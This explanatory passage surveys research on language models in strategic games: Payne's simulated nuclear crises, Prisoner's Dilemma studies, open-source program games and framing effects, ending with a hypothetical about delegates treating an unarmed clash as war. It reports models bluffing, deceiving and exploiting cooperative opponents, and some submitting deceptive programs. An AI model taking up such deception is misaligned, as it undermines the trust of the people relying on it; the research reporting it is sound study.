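In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises, a setting closer to Schelling's work on deterrence. The models used signals and deception against each other. Deception matters for commitment because a threat works only if the other side believes it, and a player with a history of bluffing may find it hard to make a sincere threat credible.

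Payne also found striking parallels with the models' behaviour in his earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Alloui-Cros. In that study, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative, which proved disastrous against hostile opponents, and Anthropic's Claude adapted flexibly. These tendencies appeared again in newer models and a very different game, so they may be fairly stable. But a model loses nothing in a simulated war, and it might behave differently if the losses were real.

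Language models can also write programs that play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models predict a program's behavior from its code, and studied the programs that models submitted when their opponents could read them. Some of these programs cooperated, some simply pursued the highest payoff, and some were deceptive. Over repeated games, the models adapted their programs to those of their opponents.

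The experiments make the theory of program games more practical, since the players no longer have to search for formal proofs. But a language model that reads a program's code and judges what it will do can be wrong, a risk FairBot avoids by relying on proofs. In Chicken, a deceptive program could look as if it will swerve and then go straight. A program that compares texts would be safe from this trick, but it would also go straight against honest programs that are worded differently.

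The wording of a game can change how a model plays. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Lorè and Heydari, who distinguish a model's ability to reason about payoffs from its response to the story that frames the game, such as whether the other player is a diplomatic contact or a casual friend. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Herr and colleagues found consistent biases linked to the game's description, the player's position and the payoffs. A model that swerves in a story about two drivers might therefore go straight in a story about two companies, even if the payoffs are the same.

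This matters for the plan in which Aliceland and Bobbesia tell their delegates to treat an unarmed clash as if it were a war. If the delegates are language models, replacing "war" with "unarmed clash" could make them more willing to demand the desert, even when their instructions assign the same payoff to both. One country might then do worse than in the original game. Before relying on them, the countries could run the delegates many times on both versions and check that they make each choice as often in one version as in the other.
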